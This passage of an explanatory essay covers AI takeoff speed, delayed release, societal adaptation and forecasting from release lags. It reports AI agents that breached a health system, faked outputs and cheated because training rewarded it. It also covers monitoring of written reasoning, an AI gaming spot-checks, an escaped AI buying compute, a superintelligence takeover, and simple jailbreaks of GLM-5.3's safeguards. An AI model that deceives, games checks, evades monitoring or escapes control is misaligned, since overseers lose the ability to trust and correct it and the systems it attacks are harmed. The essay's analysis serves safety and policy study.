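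The response is also slow compared with some takeoffs. According to the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the new Australian laws are expected to start in 2027, at least six months after the breach. A warning at the start of a fourteen-month takeoff could still lead to rules that matter, but in a three-month takeoff the rules would come too late, and only the developers would have time to act.

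Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could come true if later agents get better at hiding. The July agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and the faked outputs in their transcripts were easy to notice. It would be unwise to count on the same from more capable agents.

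### Warnings about the wrong kind of AI

All of these incidents involved language models. If superintelligence comes from the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, there may be no capable early version to misbehave. Any warning would then have to come from language models, and some of its lessons wouldn't apply to the new kind of AI.

One lesson of July was that developers should read what agents write as the agents work. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The monitoring works because language models do much of their reasoning in words that people can still mostly follow. A brain-like AI might not put its reasoning into words. In that case, a company that had relied on this method for years would have to develop a new one from scratch.

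People could also take too much reassurance from the attack. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in, and one called it "clearly unethical". Their scruples presumably come from human writing and from developers' later training. An AI that didn't learn by imitating people might not have them.

The main duties in California's law wouldn't apply to the developers of a brain-like AI, and new rules elsewhere might not either. Australia, for example, plans to regulate frontier AI, which government documents define as the most sophisticated models available. That definition would exclude a strange program that performs worse than any chatbot.

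Other lessons would still be useful. OpenAI's agents cheated partly because training had rewarded them for it. This danger could be greater for a brain-like AI, which would depend more on rewards and less on imitation. It would also help if companies had already decided who can stop an experiment, and if governments had an emergency contact that someone checks more than once a day.

But people would have to realise that the old lessons applied. The virus that caused COVID-19 was a close relative of the one that caused SARS, and most governments still didn't prepare for it. A brain-like AI would have much less in common with a chatbot than those viruses had with each other. Officials who had just spent two years writing rules for language models might think they had already dealt with the problem.

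## How societies adapt to AI they have not used

People also learn about AI by using it when nothing goes wrong. Advocates of early public release expect it to give people experience of what AI can do, reveal AI's faults, allow time to change laws and jobs, and give many people defensive tools.

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company, sells a human-level system to a hospital in 2028. Within weeks, the doctors learn that it reads scans well but is unreliable on children's doses. A nurse finds a fault that Tarn's testers never thought to look for. Over the next two years, the hospital reorganises some jobs, its IT staff use the system to find security holes in the network, and the legislature decides who pays when the system gets something wrong. If Tarn instead keeps the system to itself until 2031, the hospital and the legislature have to start all of this with a superintelligence.

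### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing increasingly capable systems so that people can get used to each one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post by two people outside the company, tries to give the strongest version of the reasoning. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. A slow takeoff would give people "more time to figure out empirically" how to make AI safe and how to adapt to it.

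The main premise is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and regulators usually respond to things that already exist. Ordinary people also get more chances to find good uses for AI and learn to resist bad ones.

According to the post, an early start would make takeoff slower mostly because of how computing power builds up. If developers stopped training new models for two years while factories kept making chips, the first model trained afterwards could use far more computing power than the last one before the pause, and progress would come in one jump. Using the chips as they arrive would spread that progress out.

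One commenter guessed that a pause gains about six months now for every three it loses later. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research as time now. If both are right, a six-month pause loses more than it gains, because the three months it loses are worth 30 months now. If the later time is only twice as valuable, the pause breaks even, but nobody has measured either number.

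The post also applies this reasoning to release. If Tarn holds a system back, a rival may sell something similar a year later, and the public will then face a bigger jump than if Tarn had released its own versions along the way. Sutskever's change of mind about gradual deployment also supports this view.

The first objection in the comments was that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter still favoured moving quickly, based on made-up odds. If takeoff is bound to be fast and AI is hard to align, moving quickly cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If unused computing matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, moving quickly raises it from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with moving quickly and 3% without. On these odds, you would have to be about 98% sure of the first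 world to prefer caution, but only because the commenter assumed that speed helps so much in the second world, which is the point in dispute.

Altman, Sutskever and another colleague suggested a different way to slow takeoff, in which the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI improves each year. Their post argues that such agreements are easier while there are few leading developers. In 2023, all of those developers were Western, but a Chinese model weakened this part of the case in 2026.

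### The adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events in which somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy tries to act on the first two steps, whereas adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

They call these three kinds of action avoidance, defence and remedy. If a criminal wants to shut down a hospital's computers, avoidance could mean better detection of intruders and a credible threat of prison. Defence means fixing the flaws the criminal would use. Remedy means backup power and a practised plan for restoring the computers.

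A society has to repeat a cycle of identifying the risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. This can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. They want developers to release systems in stages to allow more time.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named this period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability and ends when that ability becomes widely available. The buffer is temporary because copying an ability gets much cheaper once somebody has achieved it. Toner says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

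Permanently preventing an ability from spreading would therefore mean watching a growing number of people, with declining success. Toner prefers a short delay and an urgent effort to use it. Societies can lengthen this buffer either by making the ability spread later or by predicting it sooner. The American research agency DARPA did something like the second when it funded work to protect infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws had spread.

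A delay in release can therefore be useful, but only if the people who need to prepare are told what to expect. If Tarn tells hospitals in January that its unreleased system can break into their records, and similar systems become common in December, the hospitals have eleven months to prepare. Without that warning they would have no time, even though the system had existed for just as long.

### Fixing a hospital's software

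Software flaws show how quickly a buffer can run out. Suppose a hospital uses a patient-records program, and closing one flaw in it takes this long:

| Step | Who does it | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Security researchers | 2 | 0.2 |
| Confirm and report it | Researchers and the software maker | 5 | 0.5 |
| Write and test a fix | The software maker | 21 | 2.1 |
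| Release the update | The software maker | 28 | 28 |
| Install it on every machine | The hospital | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 146 | About 121 |

The times are invented, but the pattern is realistic. AI makes the first three steps ten times faster but shortens the whole process by only 17%, because the hospital still has to test the update and find a quiet night to switch off its machines.

With a 150-day buffer, the hospital can close the flaws that researchers find in the first four days, or in the first 29 days with AI's help. Any flaws they find after that will still be open to attack when criminals get the same AI.

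Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders' head start lasted about five months, until the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking skills that anybody could download. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

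Fasano and colleagues could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, though a US government testing centre also assessed the model's hacking abilities. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who is less worried. Lambert noted in early October that nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. That is mildly reassuring, but victims often take months to notice a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used.

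Defenders have also kept finding flaws. They have found more than 33,000 serious ones with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Neither of Anthropic's totals shows how many flaws have a fix, or how many hospitals have installed the fixes.

Suppose there is no buffer, and the first widely available system is far better than any human expert. Criminals can use it the evening it comes out, while the hospital needs about 121 days to close even the first flaw. The software maker used to get five reports a month and now gets 3,000 in a week. Its engineers don't understand some of the proposed fixes, and nobody has used the system long enough to know whether to trust them. The hospital's best option may be to disconnect its machines and go back to paper.

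Superhuman ability alone needn't cause this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Defenders fared worse on the early internet, when for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. But in both cases society had years to adapt.

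### Who needs access

Giving a system to defenders first, as Anthropic did, may be a better use of a buffer than selling it to everyone at once. General sale gives criminals the tool on the same day as hospitals, and criminals can use it immediately, while a hospital may have to wait for a quiet night to fix its systems. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend giving defenders early access, because the most advanced systems could find and fix flaws faster than people with older systems can exploit them.

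But the developer has to choose the defenders, and it will probably think of large software companies before small hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Anthropic's important but insufficient, and worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. A big company's fix protects them only once they install it.

Restricted access also does little for the other purposes of public use. An accountant who can't use the system won't see which parts of the job are about to disappear, and constituents won't run into problems they could raise with their legislator. A few thousand experts with early access could do most of the useful work on software flaws, but changes to jobs and laws involve nearly everybody.

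Early release also shows rivals what is possible and what customers will pay for. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 led to a rush of investment and pushed Google to release a competitor quickly. If the same happens with human-level systems, releasing them early to give people time to adapt could instead leave people less time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* accepts that a slow takeoff probably means more developers and more powerful models in circulation. Its authors hoped that an early start would limit this by keeping the number of leading companies small.

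### Using up the opportunities

Paul Christiano has a more ambitious hope for early AI, that it could leave less for a dangerous AI to exploit. He argues that well-behaved AI systems can first use up the "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain money or power that nobody has taken yet. Steven Byrnes's examples in *Foom & Doom 1* include profitable deals nobody has made, chips nobody has secured or rented, and people who haven't learned to resist manipulation.

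Earlier AI systems can make a later AI's escape less dangerous, without anyone planning it, by raising the price of chips. Suppose an AI escapes with $1 million to spend on computing power. If chips rent for $2 an hour, it can buy 500,000 hours. If thousands of firms are already running useful AI and have bid the price up to $20, it can buy only 50,000.

Byrnes answers that the amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it. Suppose a bank's software has 1,000 flaws. Human-level AI finds 600 of them, and the bank fixes those. A superintelligence then finds the other 400 in an afternoon, and it may need only one. Byrnes thinks that even after five years with mediocre AGI in use all over the world, a superintelligence could still overpower or outbid all of it. Adding more stages wouldn't help much, because at least one step would probably still be big enough for a takeover. And an AI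 able to close off every opportunity in advance would itself be powerful enough to take over.

Christiano's argument fails if AI improves in a large enough jump. But if the remaining 400 flaws were discovered 40 at a time over ten generations of AI, and the bank got each generation as soon as attackers did, attackers would never have many flaws to use. Byrnes considers such gradual progress implausible, but he is thinking of a new kind of AI that improves very abruptly, whereas language models have been released in smaller steps.

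This adaptation depends on the earlier generations being released, though. AI that improves gradually inside a company can still reach everyone else as one large jump. If Tarn goes through those ten generations privately, the bank fixes nothing in the meantime, and the tenth can exploit all 400 flaws.

### Habits that don't carry over

Even when people can use weaker systems first, they may learn the wrong habits. Suppose an office checks one in twenty of its AI's invoices. This works well if the mistakes are random, because the checks will soon catch a system that makes many. It fails against an AI that can tell which invoices people are likely to check. If the office switched to such an AI after five years of clean results, the staff would have become more confident in a method that no longer worked.

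Using AI can also make people depend on it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of American adults in which 39% of language-model users felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers. Bernardi and colleagues worry about dependence on a larger scale, where companies, governments and armies could hand over decisions to AI until people can no longer supervise them. One of their remedies is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from positions of power, which assumes the agencies are still able to do so.

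Toner accepts a similar limit. Adaptation buffers are a variation on how societies usually respond to new tools that criminals can misuse, a problem people have a lot of experience with. Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation will work for machines more capable than people, because we have no experience with them. Toner is also pessimistic about our chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years.

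### What people learn from using AI

Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If people learn what is coming by using AI, Americans should have a fairly good idea by now.

Anthropic tested something close to this in August 2026 by putting mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They disagreed about the future. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report these answers:

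| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts suitable tasks to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Among both the public and staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The researchers therefore think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories about jobs. When they put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

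Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so they had started building tools to keep track of it. Few hospitals or law firms have had to think about this problem yet.

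Other things could explain the gap. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many employees own part of the company. Much of their work is programming, which suits AI better than nursing does. Some had also used models that weren't available to the public. The survey can't separate these causes or show which group is right.

The results suggest that people can use AI every week and judge it accurately without sharing its developers' expectations. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has little reason to notice that a newer version is much better at mathematics.

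*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares how much American firms expected to use AI between 2023 and 2026 with how much they actually used it. Adoption was slower than they expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their predictions. So firms can learn to predict their own use of AI, but it took them most of three years, which is longer than a fourteen-month takeoff would last.

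### Slow adoption as a protection

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that new AI abilities reach the economy slowly, however impressive they are, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They expect this to prevent rapid mass unemployment. On this view, a hospital that had never used a human-level system would still take time to replace its staff after a superintelligence went on sale. A sudden advance in a laboratory might therefore do less harm than it seems.

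This slowness protects jobs regardless of what the developer has in its data centre. It also gives legislators some time after release, even if they had none before. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't extend the argument to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. In that case the slowness hurts the defenders, as it did with the hospital's 90 days.

They want governments to spend much more on resilience, such as security testing for schools and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help wherever an attack came from, so nobody needs to know what Tarn is hiding. They admit that this requires many agencies to work well together, and the American government isn't known for that kind of coordination. They also think restrictions on AI models can gain only a few months, because freely available models are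 only months behind the best ones.

Slow adoption protects people least when a developer uses its own system. Tarn doesn't have to negotiate a contract, retrain a workforce or get a licence before using a new system for AI research. An AI that acted on its own wouldn't have to wait for customers either.

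## Forecasting when the best systems are unreleased

People who forecast when superintelligence will arrive work mostly from what companies make public, which is a problem if the most capable systems are unreleased. How serious this is depends on which evidence they use.

| What forecasters look at | Example | What they miss if the best systems stay internal |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | Time horizons, capability indexes | Anything newer than the last release |
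| Money | World output, AI companies' revenue | Systems with no customers |
| Inputs | Computing power, spending | Better algorithms |
| Expert judgement | Surveys of forecasters | Whatever the experts haven't heard about |

### Test scores

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. It usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

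GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and the model itself usually works several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The professionals who were timed had never seen the projects before, so the times are what a new hire would need.

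METR published its latest results on public models in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

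The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

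Very long tasks may cause the opposite problem. Ajeya Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split most month-long projects. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one copy might plan a much larger project and assign the pieces to other copies. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months of skilled work. But if it works even fairly well, going from month-long to year-long tasks could take much less progress than you'd expect from the twelvefold increase in length.

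Epoch AI's broader capability index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At 14 points a year, the best score would be about 166 in early September, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored, and about 169 in early December.

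Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the best score as 174. The extra five points could be a sign of acceleration, but some of them may come from a recalculation, because the site lists GPT-4 at 122 and Epoch's earlier table listed it at 126.

Testing also delays people who rely on METR's chart. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it skips some models. In August it still had none for GPT-5.5, though the Pro version had topped Epoch's index in April.

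### What a changing release lag does to a trend

Let I(t) be the ability of the best internal system at time t, and L(t) the release lag at that time. The best public system is as capable as the best internal system was L(t) earlier:

P(t) = I(t − L(t))

The slope that outsiders observe is therefore:

P′(t) = I′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

The first part is how fast internal systems were improving when the developer built the systems that are now public. The second part corrects for changes in the lag. If the lag is constant, L′ is zero, and the public trend has the same slope as the internal trend had at that earlier time.

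Suppose the lag at Tarn, the imaginary company, grows from 3 months in January 2027 to 9 months in January 2028. The public then has Tarn's October 2026 systems in January 2027 and its April 2027 systems in January 2028. Outsiders see only six months of progress in twelve months because the lag has grown by the other six, which makes L′ 6 ÷ 12, or one half. If Tarn's systems were improving by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the public ones would improve by only 7, and newspapers would report that AI was slowing down.

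Suppose Tarn's AI had doubled the pace of its research in October 2026, to 28 points a year. With the same growing lag, the public systems would improve by 14 points, as before. Forecasters would confidently extend the old trend and miss the doubling.

A shrinking lag can instead make progress look faster than it is. In the Redwood Research post *How useful is the information you get*, Buck says OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months, and guesses that working inside an AI company is now about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. If the whole industry's lag had fallen from 10 months to 2.5 over two years, L′ would have been about −0.31, and public progress would have looked 31% faster than internal progress.

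Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024. Even on the generous assumption that a falling release lag made public progress look 31% faster, internal progress would still have sped up by about 45% (1.9 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.45). Progress on METR's time horizons sped up by only 40% that October, so a falling lag could explain most of that increase. But the assumption relies on a ten-month lag, which was one company's lag for one model, and the true effect was probably much smaller.

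A constant release lag doesn't distort a steady trend, but it delays outsiders in detecting any acceleration. Suppose Tarn always releases its systems after six months, and its research doubles in speed in January 2027. The public trend would start to bend in July. Epoch's scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and the extra progress would take about three months to reach three points. Outsiders would therefore notice the acceleration in about October, nine months after it began. In those nine months, Tarn would have made as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace.

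The lag between internal and public models was short in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. It found that by May 19, none of them was significantly more capable than the best models that companies had publicly described. Buck notes that Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for only about a month before it published test results, though ordinary customers waited roughly three months for a model of about the same general ability, Claude Fable 5, which came out on June 9.

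By November, employees were describing the internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. The delay before release may have grown since spring, or it may have stayed the same while internal progress sped up. Outsiders can't tell which, because they see only how fast the public models improve, and that depends on both the delay and the speed of internal progress.

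Insiders have less of an advantage than this may suggest, because they mostly know about their own company. DeepSeek's V3 model surprised many employees of American AI companies, and ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it.

Buck expects competition to keep the lag short until one company pulls ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its research. That company could then wait longer before each release. If Buck is right, the lag will start growing just as internal progress accelerates, and together these changes will leave the public trend looking normal.

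### When there is nothing to see

The formula works only if the public eventually gets what the developer has. It can't help with a new paradigm like the one Byrnes expects, whose forerunners might never be released or might be too weak to notice. Forecasters would then have to decide what to infer from the absence of visible forerunners.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI will become superintelligent within two years, then looks for forerunners and finds none. Their 10% estimate means that superintelligence arrives within two years in 100 out of 1,000 possible worlds. In the other 900, there are no forerunners to find.

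| Chance that forerunners would be hidden | Worlds with superintelligence coming and nothing visible | All worlds with nothing visible | Chance of superintelligence after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 990 | About 9% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | About 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 910 | About 1% |

Two people can reason correctly from the same quiet year and be reassured by very different amounts. Someone who shares Byrnes's expectations belongs near the top of the table and should be reassured very little, while someone who agrees with Christiano belongs near the bottom and should be reassured a great deal.

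Finding nothing in a year is also only very slight evidence for the first view over the second, because the chance of finding nothing is 99% on the first view and 91% on the second.

A forecaster who gives both views equal weight ends up at about 5%. In 45 of the 50 worlds that make up that 5%, forerunners would usually be hidden. So as time passes without a visible forerunner, there is less reason to worry overall, but most of the remaining worry is about an AI that would arrive without warning.

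A second year with no sign of a forerunner may be less informative than the first. If a forerunner is hidden because its developers work in secret, they will probably still be working in secret the next year.

Searching harder would make finding nothing more informative. Suppose an organisation kept in touch with small AI laboratories, asked about unusual chip orders, and so found half of the forerunners that people now miss. The chance of a forerunner staying hidden would fall from 90% to 45%, and finding nothing would lower the 10% estimate to a little under 5% instead of 9%. Flyorov learned something from the absence of papers in 1942 because he knew which physicists should have been publishing.

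### Economic output and revenue

Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff uses world output. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, has long argued that this is the wrong thing to watch, because the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, could easily come before growth speeds up.

More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return. But they might depend on different abilities and follow after different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for one that could outwit its opponents. It takes years to design products and build factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves,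 as in a cold war, and it would then add very little to economic growth.

Kokotajlo also cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. But world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

Christiano replied that things already looked unusual in 1700 if you watched the right countries. By his figures, Britain's population took 500 years to double after the year 1000, then more than doubled in the next 200. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the history supports his own view less than he had thought.

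Christiano also expects AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could use a system widely in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind. One reader added, in support of Kokotajlo, that a major new technology can reduce growth at first, while companies pay to reorganise around it.

Kokotajlo's argument shows that the absence of an economic boom is weak evidence of safety, though he acknowledges it doesn't show that a boom will come too late. In 2026, world output grew at about its usual rate while AI systems proved famous theorems and broke into other companies' servers.

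Revenue reacts faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

This apparent acceleration could occur even if neither company's growth rate rose, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

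Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it was the larger company. In the third quarter its revenue rose 47%, a rate of about 4.7-fold a year. The slower growth might mean that customers had less use for better models, the company was short of chips, or it was using more of its chips for research. Revenue would look the same in all three cases, but only the third would bring superintelligence closer.

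### Inputs

Data centres are hard to hide, so analysts can estimate how many chips a company has from sales figures, building permits and electricity use, whether or not it releases anything. According to Globaia, AI computing power is growing about fivefold a year.

To get a date from this, forecasters need a rough idea of how much computing a superintelligence would take. One yardstick is the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, since that is evidently enough to produce a competent adult. Greenblatt estimated this at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-3 in 2020, and about 67 times as much to train GPT-4.

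Neither model could do everything a competent adult can, so computing power alone isn't enough. One explanation is that today's methods learn far less efficiently than a brain. In that case, a better method might need no more computing power than many groups already have, and forecasters can't use the growth in chips to predict when it will be discovered. Another explanation is that a lifetime is the wrong comparison, because it leaves out the evolution that produced many of the brain's abilities before the person was born.

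Cotra took this second possibility into account in an influential 2020 forecast. Its most demanding yardstick was the computing done by every brain in the history of evolution, roughly 10<sup>41</sup> operations. With fivefold growth a year, training compute would take about 25 years to rise from what one human brain does in a lifetime to that figure. If GPT-3 marks the start, the range runs from 2020 to 2045, assuming such growth could continue that long. Release decisions don't affect this estimate, but a 25-year range doesn't help much with planning.

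A forecaster who counts chips will also miss improvements in algorithms. Suppose that each year computing power grows fivefold and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, so effective computing power grows 15-fold. If AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms contribute a factor of nine and effective computing power grows 45-fold a year. Progress has sped up by about 40%, measured by how quickly effective computing power doubles, but the forecaster sees fivefold growth in both cases.

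### Figures from developers

Outsiders need figures from the developers to detect that kind of acceleration. METR's study of Anthropic is the best example so far. It used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index to compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the 95% confidence interval for the speed-up at 1.5 to 2.8. It also relays two possible reasons the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

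Lorica notes that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report might not have settled much, since METR thought a lot of it could be interpreted in several ways.

If companies also published a less sensitive figure, the date on which they first used each model internally, outsiders could calculate the lag and how fast it was changing. They could then divide the public slope by 1 − L′ to get the rate of internal progress. In Tarn's case, 14 points a year divided by one half gives 28, which reveals the acceleration. Since a company would give the date only after releasing the model, the date would reveal little to competitors. But the outsiders' figures would still be out of date by the length of the lag, and they would never include a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan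 to release.

### How the forecasts did in 2026

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of less than about 40 | About a working week, for a model announced in September |
| *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026 | Time horizon without written reasoning passes 7 minutes by 2028 and reaches 30 minutes by the end of the decade | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |
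| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every desk job by 2047 or 2050 | Not yet known |

In January, Cotra forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by December. The best measured model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra assumed that progress would be only a little faster than in previous years. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra decided that 24 hours by December was no longer plausible and guessed more than 100.

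A simple extrapolation from February would have worked well. Starting at 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours in early September, close to the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra, and about 95 hours at the end of the year. In January, though, Cotra had to choose between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one that might have been noise.

The *Think Fast* forecast predicted how much models could do without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because people monitor AI partly by reading that reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the test was almost too easy to measure the model, so the estimate is imprecise. But even the low end of its full range, 8 minutes, is above what the forecasters had expected by 2028.

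ARC-AGI-3 was a different kind of surprise. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 to test how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles. People could solve all of the puzzles, but the best models scored below 1%. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as calling GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change." In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

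Forecasters can't draw a trend from a single score near zero. The previous version of the test would have been a better guide, since the best models went from 3% to over 95% on it in eighteen months. Epoch's index showed little unusual, with GPT-6 Astra almost exactly on trend. A combined index can measure overall progress accurately and still miss a sudden gain in one ability, and that ability could matter more for AI research than the average.

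In all three cases, forecasters underestimated progress in models that the public could use, so secrecy did not cause these surprises.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 2047 and the median expert 2050. Someone who answered 2047 but saw a 20% chance that it wouldn't happen this century would put the chance of it happening by 2047 at only 40%.

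Unreleased models can't explain such late dates. If the panel's members had seen every system inside the companies that spring, the best would have been perhaps three months ahead of the public ones. Seeing those systems would have moved a forecast by twenty years only if it changed the members' minds about what AI still can't do. The survey of Anthropic's staff and the American public found the same pattern, with broad agreement about current AI and very different expectations for 2030.

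The panel's milestone also covers every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate can delay it. AI could automate its own research long before it beat the best family lawyers. If that research led to superintelligence, the milestone would arrive at about the same time, and a forecast of it would give no advance warning.

In February, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely over the next three to five years. Less than four weeks of the year remain, and no public evidence suggests that it has happened. But if it had happened in November, outsiders probably wouldn't know yet.
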